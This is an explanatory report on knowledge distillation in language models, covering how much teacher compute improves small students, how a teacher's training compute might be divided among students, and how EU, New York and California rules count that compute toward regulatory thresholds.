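Lu and Liu confirmed part of the law. When their students relied mainly on the teacher, the teacher's loss alone predicted the improvement on text like the training data, but not on other text. A 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 300 billion tokens and an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion had almost the same perplexity, 10.2 and 10.0. On text like the training data, the smaller teacher improved a 1.7-billion-parameter student's perplexity by 3.3 percent and the larger by 3.2 percent. On other text,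 the smaller teacher improved it by 7.6 percent and the larger by 5.4 percent. Lu and Liu suggest that the smaller teacher helped more because it had learned from more text.

Their comparisons hold the student's text equal and leave out the teacher's compute, but their results can be used to roughly account for it. Training with an 8-billion-parameter teacher takes about 2.6 times as much compute per token. The best such teacher improved perplexity by 4.3 percent on familiar text and 8.9 percent on other text. Doubling the training text of a 1.7-billion-parameter model took less compute and improved perplexity by about 7 and 11 percent.

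A teacher the same size as the student adds only a third to the compute per token. Using that extra compute to train on more text instead would improve perplexity by roughly 3 percent on familiar text and 4.5 percent on other text. Distilling from the best teacher of this size improved it by 3.3 and 7.6 percent. If that teacher already exists, distillation is about as effective as training on more text for familiar text, and more effective for other text.

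Mistral reused an existing teacher on a large scale for *Ministral 3* (2026). It pruned its 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 to 14 billion parameters, then to 8 billion and 3 billion, and retrained each smaller model with the original as the teacher. Each retraining used 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3. In Mistral's tests, the 8-billion-parameter base model scored 79.3 on a revised version of MMLU, and Qwen3-8B scored 79.4.

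At 3 trillion tokens, training the 8-billion-parameter model and running its teacher would take about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Making the 14-billion-parameter model it came from would add as much as another 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP, for a total of up to about 6.9 × 10²³, or about 40 percent of the compute used to train Qwen3-8B. This total excludes the training of Mistral Small 3.1, which Mistral had already released. Much of the saving probably comes from starting with that model's weights.

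Mistral also tried a stronger teacher, Mistral Medium 3, for pretraining the 14-billion-parameter model. The student did worse than with Mistral Small 3.1, even though the comparison did not count the larger teacher's extra compute. Mistral takes this as confirmation of the capacity gap, but the student had started from pruned Mistral Small weights, which may have made Mistral Small 3.1 easier to copy. The stronger teacher did help in later tuning.

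Goyal and colleagues object that comparisons at equal compute do not reflect how developers work. Developers can save a teacher's outputs while training it, or run the teacher on cheaper chips that are unsuitable for large training runs. But saving the outputs removes only the compute needed to run the teacher, and cheaper chips lower the price without reducing the number of operations. If the teacher has no other use, the comparison still has to include the compute used to train it.

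Their stronger objection is that text may become scarcer than compute, which would make it more useful to compare how much each method gets from a fixed amount of text. When they trained student and teacher on the same trillion tokens, distillation generally beat training without a teacher on standard benchmarks. The student had 1 billion parameters and the teacher had 8 billion. For those sizes, Busbridge's law predicts almost the same loss with the teacher (2.144) as without (2.142). The data and training methods differed, but the comparison again suggests that models with equal loss can have different benchmark scores. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also found that, when data is the limit, distilling a model into another of the same kind can beat well-tuned supervised pretraining.

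The law covers only students that match a teacher's probabilities on existing text. Busbridge's team expects its broader findings to apply to training on teacher-written text as well, but did not test this. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise limits the law to pretraining on existing text. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) fits separate laws for students that learn from their own answers, which also include a limit on how much a stronger teacher can help.

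The evidence favors distillation more when the goal is to teach a small model to reason. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) collects two comparisons with reinforcement learning. A model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 averaged 71.55 across benchmarks, while its counterpart trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 58.45. The gap was much smaller for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, which averaged 60.71 with distillation and 58.91 with reinforcement learning. Both companies already had the stronger reasoning model used as the teacher, so these comparisons leave out the compute used to train it.

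## How should a teacher's compute be shared among its students?

Training a teacher is what accountants call a joint cost, a single expense that yields several products. Feeding a sheep, for example, produces both wool and meat, and no measurement shows how much of the feed went into the wool. Developers have the same problem when one large model teaches several small ones and also serves paying customers. They can add up the compute used to train the large model, but they have to choose how to divide it, and the right choice depends on what they want to know.

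### The bill for one student

Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, then distills it into a student with 8 billion parameters, also on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the teacher and 7.2 × 10²³ for the student. The teacher's forward passes, which produce its probabilities for the student's text, take another 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In the last two rows of this table, the teacher has five students of the same size, all trained on the same text.

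| Compute counted | FLOP per student | Multiple of the student's own training |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Student's training and the forward passes | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 |
| All of the above and the teacher's training | 9.1 × 10²⁴ | 12.7 |
| Student's training, the forward passes and a fifth of the teacher's training | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 |
| Student's training, a fifth of the forward passes and a fifth of the teacher's training | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 |

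In the last row, the developer runs the teacher once, stores its probabilities and uses them for all five students.

The forward passes take N_T/(3N_S) times as much compute as the student's training, or 2.92 times here. The teacher's training takes N_T D_T/(N_S D_S) times as much, or 8.75. With n identical students, the multiple for each is therefore:

1 + 2.92 + 8.75/n, if the developer runs the teacher again for each student

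1 + (2.92 + 8.75)/n, if the developer stores the outputs and reuses them

| Students | Teacher run again each time | Outputs stored and shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 1.1 |

The multiple falls mostly with the first few added students. If the developer runs the teacher again for each student, adding a second student lowers the multiple by 4.4, while adding an eleventh lowers it by only 0.08. The multiple stays above 3.9 however many students there are, unless the developer also shares the teacher's forward passes among them.

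If the developer saves the teacher's outputs while training it, the multiple is 9.75 for one student and 2.75 for each of five students. This works only for text that the teacher also trains on.

### A published bill

Meta's *Llama-3.2-1B*, a model card for two small models that learned partly from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, lists some of these items. Training took 370,000 GPU hours for the 1-billion-parameter model and 460,000 for the 3-billion-parameter one. Producing the teachers' outputs for both took another 86,000 GPU hours, about a tenth of the training total.

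That is much less than in the worked example, and Meta can't have run the larger teacher over all of the text. Processing 9 trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even at top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, Meta's chips could do less than half of that computation in 86,000 chip-hours.

The teacher's share also looks smaller in GPU hours than in operations. If both students trained on the full 9 trillion tokens, the 6ND rule implies they ran at only about 5 and 11 percent of the chips' peak 16-bit speed. If the teachers ran at a more typical 40 percent, their forward passes took about half as many operations as the two students' training.

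The card does not include the compute used to train the teachers. Training them on 15 trillion tokens each took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, nearly 30 times as much as training both students.

### How many students pay for a teacher

In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni (2026) measured the electricity used to fine-tune open models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, with and without a 32-billion-parameter teacher. Running the teacher and storing its outputs took 11 kilowatt-hours, regardless of the student's size. That was about two-thirds of the 16.9 kilowatt-hours used for the smallest student. Fine-tuning the same model without a teacher took 7.0 kilowatt-hours.

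The distilled students stopped improving sooner, so their own training used slightly less energy. The saving was 1.1 kilowatt-hours for the smallest student, 2.1 for the middle one and 3.1 for the largest. Dividing 11 by each saving shows that about ten, six and four students, respectively, must share the stored outputs before distillation saves energy. Trial runs with different settings also count as students, so a developer may reach these numbers before releasing anything.

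These break-even points are too favorable to distillation at the larger sizes, because they don't account for quality. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model reached 78 percent of the teacher's average score, compared with 90 percent for the one trained without a teacher. At 13 billion parameters, the figures were 82 and 99 percent. Lambert and Luccioni also left out the energy used to train the teacher.

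To apply the same division to the example, suppose the 8-billion-parameter student could reach the same quality without a teacher, but would need 45 trillion tokens instead of 15. That would take 2.16 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each student that learns from stored outputs saves 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Five students would save enough to cover the teacher's training, or six if the developer has to run the finished teacher once to produce the outputs. If the developer runs the teacher again for every student, each distilled student takes more compute than training without a teacher would, so adding students can't make up for the compute used to train the teacher.

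### Four ways to divide the cost

The marginal compute of a student is the extra compute needed to make one more. In the example, once the teacher exists, this is 3.9 times the compute used to train the student itself, or just the student's own training compute if the teacher's outputs are already stored. A developer deciding whether to add a student to the family should use the marginal compute, because the teacher has already been trained. But if the developer has not yet trained the teacher and wants it for nothing else, the marginal compute of the first student is 12.7 times its own training compute.

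Adding up the students' marginal compute understates the developer's total because it leaves out the teacher's training. If the teacher is run afresh for each of five students, the developer uses 2.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the marginal figures sum to 1.41 × 10²⁵. Counting the teacher's training in full for every student gives 4.56 × 10²⁵, which is too high.

To account for all the compute used, the students' shares of the teacher's training compute must add up to the total. Equal shares do, but they give odd results when the students differ in size. Training a 1-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²² FLOP, and a fifth of the teacher's training compute is 14 times that. A developer could instead make each student's share proportional to its own training compute, so that the share is the same multiple of that compute for every student. But a larger student doesn't make the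 teacher take more compute to train, so there is no strong reason to assign it a larger share.

Sharing by use divides the teacher's training compute in proportion to the tokens it processes for each purpose. This is a natural choice when the teacher is also a product. If the teacher in the example processes 60 trillion tokens for customers and 15 trillion for the student, the student's share is a fifth, and its multiple is again 5.7. The share isn't final until the developer retires the teacher, because further customer use lowers it.

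Busbridge and colleagues handle this case differently. In one of their four scenarios, a developer who also plans to sell access to the teacher counts none of the teacher's training compute toward the student, which in effect assigns all of it to the customers. That is reasonable if the developer would have trained the same model for customers anyway. Their formula also allows weights between zero and one on teacher training, so the five-way split is equivalent to a weight of 0.2.

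The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, assigns each student a share of the total compute, taking into account what that student could do alone. If students join a group one at a time, each adds some amount to the minimum compute the group needs. A student's share is the average of that amount over every possible joining order. When identical students all need the teacher, their shares are equal.

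A student's share under the Shapley value depends on whether it could reach the same quality without the teacher. Suppose one student and one product share a teacher whose outputs the developer saves during training. If the product joins first, it is assigned the teacher's 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the student adds only its own 7.2 × 10²³. If the student joins first, it can train without a teacher for 2.16 × 10²⁴. The student's share is the average of its two figures, 1.44 × 10²⁴, or twice its own training compute. If the student could not reach that quality without the teacher, its share would be 5.4 times its own training compute. The Shapley value is the fairest of these rules in principle, but it depends on estimating the compute for a training run that nobody has done.

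The total compute used to produce the student is the undivided 12.7 times, or 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, however many other students the teacher has. A newcomer with no access to anyone else's models would need that much to repeat the same steps, though training the student without a teacher might take less. Adding this figure across models would overstate their combined compute, because it would count a shared teacher once for every student.

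### Unreleased teachers and chains of teachers

Some teachers never become products. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth, the teacher for its smaller Llama 4 models, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If a teacher has no other use, all of its training compute should be divided among its students. If the developer meant to sell it and then gave up, an account of spending could attribute some of that compute to a failed product instead. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the developer had planned to sell the teacher.

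Unreleased teachers are part of a larger gap between what a model's training run costs and what its developer spends on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. For two Chinese developers, they estimate 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to uses such as experiments, synthetic text and models that the companies never released. Final runs may account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Even so, counting all of a teacher's training compute toward its student can leave out much of what the developer spent to make the student.

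A teacher may also have had a teacher. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model in the example learned from a 400-billion-parameter model, with 15 trillion tokens at each stage. Training the largest model takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and running it over its student's text takes another 1.2 × 10²⁵. Counting this compute raises the 8-billion-parameter model's multiple from 12.7 to 79. If each teacher's total compute, including its share of its own teacher's, is split among five students, and each student needs separate forward passes, the multiple is 11. An earlier teacher's share shrinks at each step, so the smallest model is assigned only one twenty-fifth of the largest model's training compute.

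A chain of models can also be circular, with a teacher trained from its own student's base model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the compute for R1, one of V3's teachers. But the released version of R1 started from V3's base model, so adding all of R1's compute to V3's would count that base twice. Totaling the compute for a chain therefore requires listing the separate training runs and counting each one once.

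### Someone else's teacher

A developer can download an open-weight teacher for free, so the only teacher compute to count is what the developer uses to run it. In the example, adding that compute brings the student's total to 3.9 times its own training compute. Nobody knows how many students an open model has, so the average share of the teacher's training compute per student can't be calculated.

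Casper and colleagues would not count the compute used to train free, openly available models toward the total of a developer who uses them. They argue that anyone can already use such models without effort, and that records of how they were made are often unreliable. The world's total is still correct if the original developer counts the training compute once. They suggest an exception for models that the same developer released recently, for example within the past six months, since a company could otherwise avoid counting its compute by publishing a half-finished model.

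Two companies can therefore use the same teacher and have to count different amounts of its training compute. Nvidia distilled small models from Llama 3.1 8B and would count none of that teacher's training compute. Meta released Llama 3.2 two months after Llama 3.1, so under the exception it would have to count the training compute of both of Llama 3.2's teachers.

Developers usually get much less text from a rival's teacher, which they can use only through a paid service. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to make more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that even 10 million exchanges may have yielded 100 billion tokens.

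If the rival's model is the size of the teacher in the example, processing 100 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 2 percent of the student's training compute. The buyer usually can't know the model's size, so Casper and colleagues would let developers estimate the compute from its market value. At $10 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens cost $1 million. If a chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 25 percent of its peak, within the ranges Denain and Wu use, $1 million buys about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 62 percent of the student's training compute.

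The estimate from the price is about 30 times the direct estimate. Part of the gap is profit and the inefficiency of writing answers one token at a time, but part may be the seller recovering what it spent on training. To that extent, each buyer already pays a share of the teacher's training cost. The price is a poor guide when the seller charges less than its costs, or when the buyer goes through resellers or gets access by fraud.

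### Synthetic text and Epoch AI's database

When a teacher writes training text, the total includes the compute used to write it instead of the compute for the forward passes. For phi-4, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case, writing the text took an estimated amount of about 25 percent of pretraining compute, so the total is about 1.25 times pretraining compute.

The share is modest partly because phi-4 was trained on the same text many times. It has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Roughly 5.5 trillion of those tokens were synthetic or rewritten by a model, but they came from only about 580 billion distinct tokens, so each teacher-generated token was used nine or ten times on average. This reuse reduces the teacher compute needed per training token even with a single student, much as reusing stored probabilities across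 several students reduces the teacher compute needed per student.

The 25 percent covers running the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, but not training it. Epoch AI's speculativeestimate for OpenAI's o1 is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch assumes that most of that compute went into GPT-4o. Counting all of it toward phi-4 would raise the multiple to nearly 50. But GPT-4o also served very many users, so dividing its training compute in proportion to use would bring the multiple back to little more than 1.25.

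Epoch AI's database of AI models, which many estimates of training efficiency rely on, leaves out most of this compute. Epoch AI's *Records* defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning. The database has a field for the base model that a developer fine-tuned but none for a teacher, and it excludes the compute used to generate synthetic text. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* raises the question of whether to count a larger model's compute when it writes a smaller model's training data, but doesn't settle it.

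Epoch AI's *Estimation* includes "pretrained base models used as components" in a model's training compute, a rule that, read literally, covers a student pruned from its teacher. In the example, the database would list 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a student that starts from the teacher's weights and 7.2 × 10²³ for one that learns only from the teacher's probabilities. Their recorded compute would differ almost tenfold, even though both students depend on the same teacher and may perform about equally well.

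A practical argument for the narrow count is that requiring the full count would leave many more entries in the database blank. Only 38 percent of its 3,731 models have a figure for training compute, and developers often don't name the teacher or report how much text it processed. Lambert and Luccioni recommend that developers publish both the student's own energy use and the total for the whole process, and state how many times they expect to reuse the teacher's outputs. If developers reported compute the same way, including the teacher's training, readers could apply whichever rule fits their question.

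## How do laws and reporting standards count a teacher's compute?

Several laws place extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for capability, which is harder to measure in advance. A small distilled model can get much of its ability from a teacher above the threshold, even when its own training falls far below it. Current rules in the European Union, California and New York generally do not count the teacher's training compute toward the small model's total. There are exceptions, and New York briefly had a different rule.

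### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced. Its provider must evaluate it, manage its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Providers of general-purpose models, usually those trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, have lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out which compute providers count toward each threshold. For the lower threshold, they count only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. For the higher one, they count cumulative compute, which as a general rule means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The annex's exclusions include "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation", so the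 compute used to train a teacher, which the annex calls a parent model, doesn't count.

The law firm DLA Piper writes in a summary that providers of distilled or quantized versions of a large model must take into account the compute used to create the original. That is reasonable for a quantized model, which keeps the original's weights in rounded form, but the official text contradicts it for a distilled model.

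The firm may have had in mind another passage, where the Commission treats any later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle. The Commission mentions distillation as one technique that makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If it regarded a student as a later stage of the provider's own teacher, the student would share the teacher's duties regardless of its own compute. But a lifecycle starts with a large pretraining run, and students such as Gemma 3 4B have their own, which suggests they start their own lifecycles.

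Two other rules add some of the teacher's compute back to the cumulative count. If a model trains on synthetic text that is not public, the provider counts the forward passes that generated it, including those for discarded text, so a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 counts all 100. If a model starts from existing weights, the provider counts the compute used to train those weights, so the count for a student pruned from its teacher includes all of the teacher's training compute.

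The annex does not mention the forward passes that produce a teacher's probabilities. The exclusion covers only the teacher's training, so the general rule seems to include these passes, but a provider could argue otherwise. Counting them can put a model over the threshold. If a student with 8 billion parameters and a teacher with 400 billion are each trained on 15 trillion tokens, training takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for the student and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for the teacher. Running the teacher over 15 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

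| How the student learns | Compute counted toward 10²⁵ FLOP | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| From probabilities saved while the teacher trained | 7.2 × 10²³ | Probably not |
| From probabilities produced afterwards | 1.3 × 10²⁵ if the forward passes count, 7.2 × 10²³ if not | Unclear |
| From teacher-written text that is public | 7.2 × 10²³ | No |
| From teacher-written text that is private | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
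| By ordinary training, starting from the teacher's pruned weights | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The totals differ by a factor of about 50, although the student's size and teacher are the same in every row. A provider close to the threshold could lower its count by publishing its synthetic text or starting the student from random weights.

Even the student's own compute can be hard to estimate. One of the annex's worked examples is an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 GPU hours to train, which matches Meta's figures for Llama 3.2 1B. The Commission assumes that the chips ran at half their peak speed and estimates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The 6ND rule, which the Commission also accepts, gives about 5.4 × 10²² FLOP for Llama 3.2 1B. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the lower threshold and differ by far more than the 30 percent margin of error that the Commission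 allows.

Casper and colleagues describe the April 2025 draft of the European Commission's guidelines as counting teacher models, but the final text of July 2025 does not count them. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission notes that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. As of April 2026, the Commission's published answers to common questions still gave the July 2025 thresholds. According to those answers, the Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP for the stricter duties if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A very capable student could therefore face these duties even though its teacher's training doesn't count.

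### New York and California

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to "frontier models", defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also applied to any model distilled from one of these if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. Its definition of distillation included training on a larger model's output, so it covered students that learned from text as well as those that learned from probabilities.

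Under this approach, no one had to divide the teacher's compute among its students. A student fell under the law because its teacher did, and the only new figure needed was the cost of the student's final training run.

The rule would still not have covered most small models. At the chip price and speed assumed earlier, $5 million buys about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what Google used to train Gemma 3 27B. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $1.6 million, too little for the law to apply, however large its teacher was.

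The student also had to have capabilities "similar or equivalent" to the teacher's, a condition that many small students would fail. The definition excluded models distilled from other distilled models. The duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, so a startup that cheaply copied a rival's model would have had no duties.

The distillation rule lasted about three months. Hochul had signed the act on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, and on March 27, 2026 she signed a replacement that takes effect in January 2027. The new text, the New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the cost test and any mention of distillation.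 Developers count operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" toward the threshold.

Cooley notes that this definition comes almost word for word from California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the counted compute in California as initial training plus later fine-tuning or modifications. Under both laws, a student trained from random weights can therefore stay far below the threshold, no matter how much compute its teacher took.

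Pruning is probably different, because cutting down a large model and retraining it looks like a material modification. The count would then begin with the teacher's original run, as it does in the EU. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, made a similar distinction. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. That threshold would have applied to developers who reused a large model's weights, but not to those who only trained on its outputs.

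New York's law leaves out distillation, but the omission matters less because the law also regulates the company that trains the teacher. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above the threshold, even if it never releases the model. If its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using such models internally. California has the same requirement. A large company with an unreleased teacher trained with more than 10²⁶ operations still has these duties, but it doesn't have to publish a separate transparency report for a student below that level.

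New York could clarify the treatment of distilled models more easily than California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulator can make rules that shape how the law works, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature to update definitions.

### Counting everything upstream

Casper and colleagues propose that regulators adopt a much broader count. Developers would count all the compute they use to produce the final system, including data generation and the training of any teacher they built themselves. Free, openly available models would be exempt unless the same developer had released them recently.

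Their main target is what they call the distillation loophole, in which a developer trains a large teacher, transfers its abilities to a student and reports only the student's compute. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose $6 million budget leaves out the cost of its teacher, R1.

The example is a weak one because R1 started from V3's own base model, so the missing compute is mainly R1's reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early version of R1, at about a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute. If R1 took a similar amount, counting it would raise V3's total by roughly 20 percent. The loophole is much larger when the teacher is a separate, larger model, as Behemoth was for Meta's smaller Llama 4 models.

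Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for compute and for money. Text written by a model takes a lot of compute but costs little, so a developer facing only a compute threshold could stay under it by paying more for text written by people, which takes no compute. A developer facing only a money threshold could stay under it by switching to text written by a model. They would require an itemized report that auditors could check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption.

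The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends a narrower count. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute advises developers to leave out discarded versions of a model and operations repeated only to save memory. It also advises them to treat several networks as one model only if they trained the networks at least partly together. The brief never mentions distillation, but Casper and colleagues infer that it permits the loophole. That is a fair reading, because a developer normally finishes training the teacher before the student starts learning from it.

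### Which count suits a threshold

The argument for a narrow count is mostly practical. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends considering only the large pretraining run, because scaling laws relate its compute to capability and because measuring again after every later change would be impractical. A developer can estimate pretraining compute before training begins. In a 2025 study for the Commission's research center, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues add that outsiders such as cloud companies may be able to verify compute use without seeing trade secrets. Checking a teacher's contribution would also require records of which model taught which, and if the teacher belongs to a rival, the student's developer may not know how much compute was used to train it.

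A narrow count also does less harm if the threshold is only meant to find the leading models. Erben and colleagues suggest using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced. A student is usually weaker than its teacher, so a regulator that already supervises the teacher may gain little from supervising the student too. This reasoning fails when the regulator does not supervise the teacher, for example because the teacher's developer is abroad and never releases the model in the regulator's country.

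The argument for a broad count is that the student's own training explains less and less of what the student can do. Epoch AI warns that as leading developers distill more of their models, rules that count only the student's training run will increasingly underestimate capability. A narrow count also gives developers a reason to move compute from the student's training to the teacher's.

But a full count can overestimate capability just as badly. The proposal by Casper and colleagues would require Meta to count the training compute of both teachers of Llama 3.2 1B. That adds about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than a hundred times what the 6ND rule gives for the student and not far below the EU's threshold for the most advanced models. A 1-billion-parameter model is much less capable than those models. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students, as in the cost-sharing rules described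 earlier, doesn't solve this, because a student's capability doesn't depend on how many other students its teacher has trained.

The compute that the student would have needed to reach the same level without a teacher would be a better guide to capability. In the earlier example, that was three times the student's own training compute, while the full count was nearly 13 times. But developers would have to estimate the compute for a training run that never took place, and they would have a strong incentive to estimate low. Testing what a distilled model can do is likely to be more reliable than any of these counts. The Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based directly on capabilities once suitable tests exist, and the Commission can already use such evidence to designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP.

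## Why are the gains largest in small models?

A small model can learn from a much better one, and its developer has enough text to train it far past the compute-optimal point. The largest models have no better teacher and much less text for each parameter.

### How large the difference is

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's MMLU-Pro score to its training compute, release period and developer. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The best models' compute had grown nearly 5,000-fold, enough to account for the whole rise in the top score. Much of this evidence relies on outsiders' guesses about proprietary models' compute, but scale remained the main driver when the team excluded those guesses.

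Methods mattered more below the frontier. The least compute that any major developer used to reach a score of 15 percent (corrected for guessing) fell 50-fold, from 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

But Muralidharan and colleagues made Minitron 4B from Nemotron-4 15B, which took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If all of that compute is counted, training compute rises sixfold from Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B instead of falling 50-fold. Only a developer who already has the larger model saves compute.

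Teacher models may also explain some of the differences between companies. In the regression, Microsoft and Nvidia are about 60 times as efficient as small developers, while DeepSeek is only 2.3 times as efficient. Microsoft trained its phi models heavily on model-written text, and Nvidia makes small models by pruning and distilling larger ones. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible sources of a company's advantage, but they exclude the teachers from their compute figures.

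### Teachers, text and use

A developer making an 8-billion-parameter model can choose among many stronger teachers, but no stronger teacher exists for a developer training the best model in the world. Lu and Liu point out that the best teacher available in that case is often a model from the previous generation, which was smaller or had less training.

Their experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter student include small-scale versions of this arrangement. A 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens raised the student's average benchmark score by 1.3 percent, which they present as a striking success. But the student's perplexity got slightly worse, and the benchmark gain is small enough to be random variation between runs. A teacher of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens improved the student's perplexity on unfamiliar text, but only about a third as much as the best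 large teacher did.

Pruning is unavailable at the frontier for the same reason, since there is no larger and better model to cut down. For smaller models, it can mean much less additional training. In *Minitron-SSM* (2025), Nvidia compressed an 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, into a 4-billion-parameter one using only 380 billion more. By comparison, Llama 3.2 3B was trained on 9 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 3B on 18 trillion.

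The same amount of text, the other resource, also improves a small model more than a large one. Suppose a developer has 36 trillion tokens, as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. The last column uses the refitted Chinchilla formula to estimate how much a model's loss falls if the developer trains it on all of this text instead of stopping at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Fall in loss from the extra text |
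|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 36,000 | 0.33 |
| 8 billion | 4,500 | 0.14 |
| 70 billion | 510 | 0.05 |
| 405 billion | 89 | 0.02 |
| 1.8 trillion | 20 | 0 |

The largest model needs all the text just to reach the compute-optimal ratio. The figures for the smallest models are probably too high, because the formula overestimates the benefit of extra text at extreme ratios.

Developers also have more reason to spend extra training compute on small models. A model that runs on a phone or handles millions of routine requests has to use little compute per token. Buyers of a frontier model are usually paying for answers that a cheaper model can't give.

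Small-scale experiments also take less compute, so a developer can run more of them. Mertens and colleagues found some sign that companies with smaller models use compute more efficiently, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

### Slow progress in methods, fast progress in scores

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper mostly by MIT researchers, seems to suggest the opposite. It found that better methods have helped small training runs far less than large ones.

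"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" reports experiments that replaced components of a small Transformer with older versions, including the optimizer, the normalization and the positional encoding. Most of these changes affected efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements since the LSTM made small training runs 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding rough estimates from other research for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers brings the total to about 76 times.

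At a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the estimated gain over the LSTM is about 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for a factor of 3.7, and both gains grow with compute. The total is uncertain because it is extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. The abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gave 6,930.

Training time also suggests faster progress at small scale. According to a footnote in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. But training time can fall without any gain in efficiency per FLOP. FlashAttention, for example, makes attention run faster without reducing the number of operations.

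The puzzle arises partly because "small" can describe either a model or its training run. The MIT experiments found slow progress in small training runs, but many small models now come from large training runs. Training Llama 3 8B took about 55 times the 2023 compute budget in the MIT extrapolation. Overtraining a small model uses a lot of compute, and a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM should be large at that scale.

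But that can't explain the progress since 2022, because the models of 2022 were already Transformers. The measured rate of progress depends heavily on the baseline. In the MIT extrapolation, a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models gains about 63 percent a year in efficiency over LSTMs. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the same series has a constant twofold advantage, so it shows no progress.

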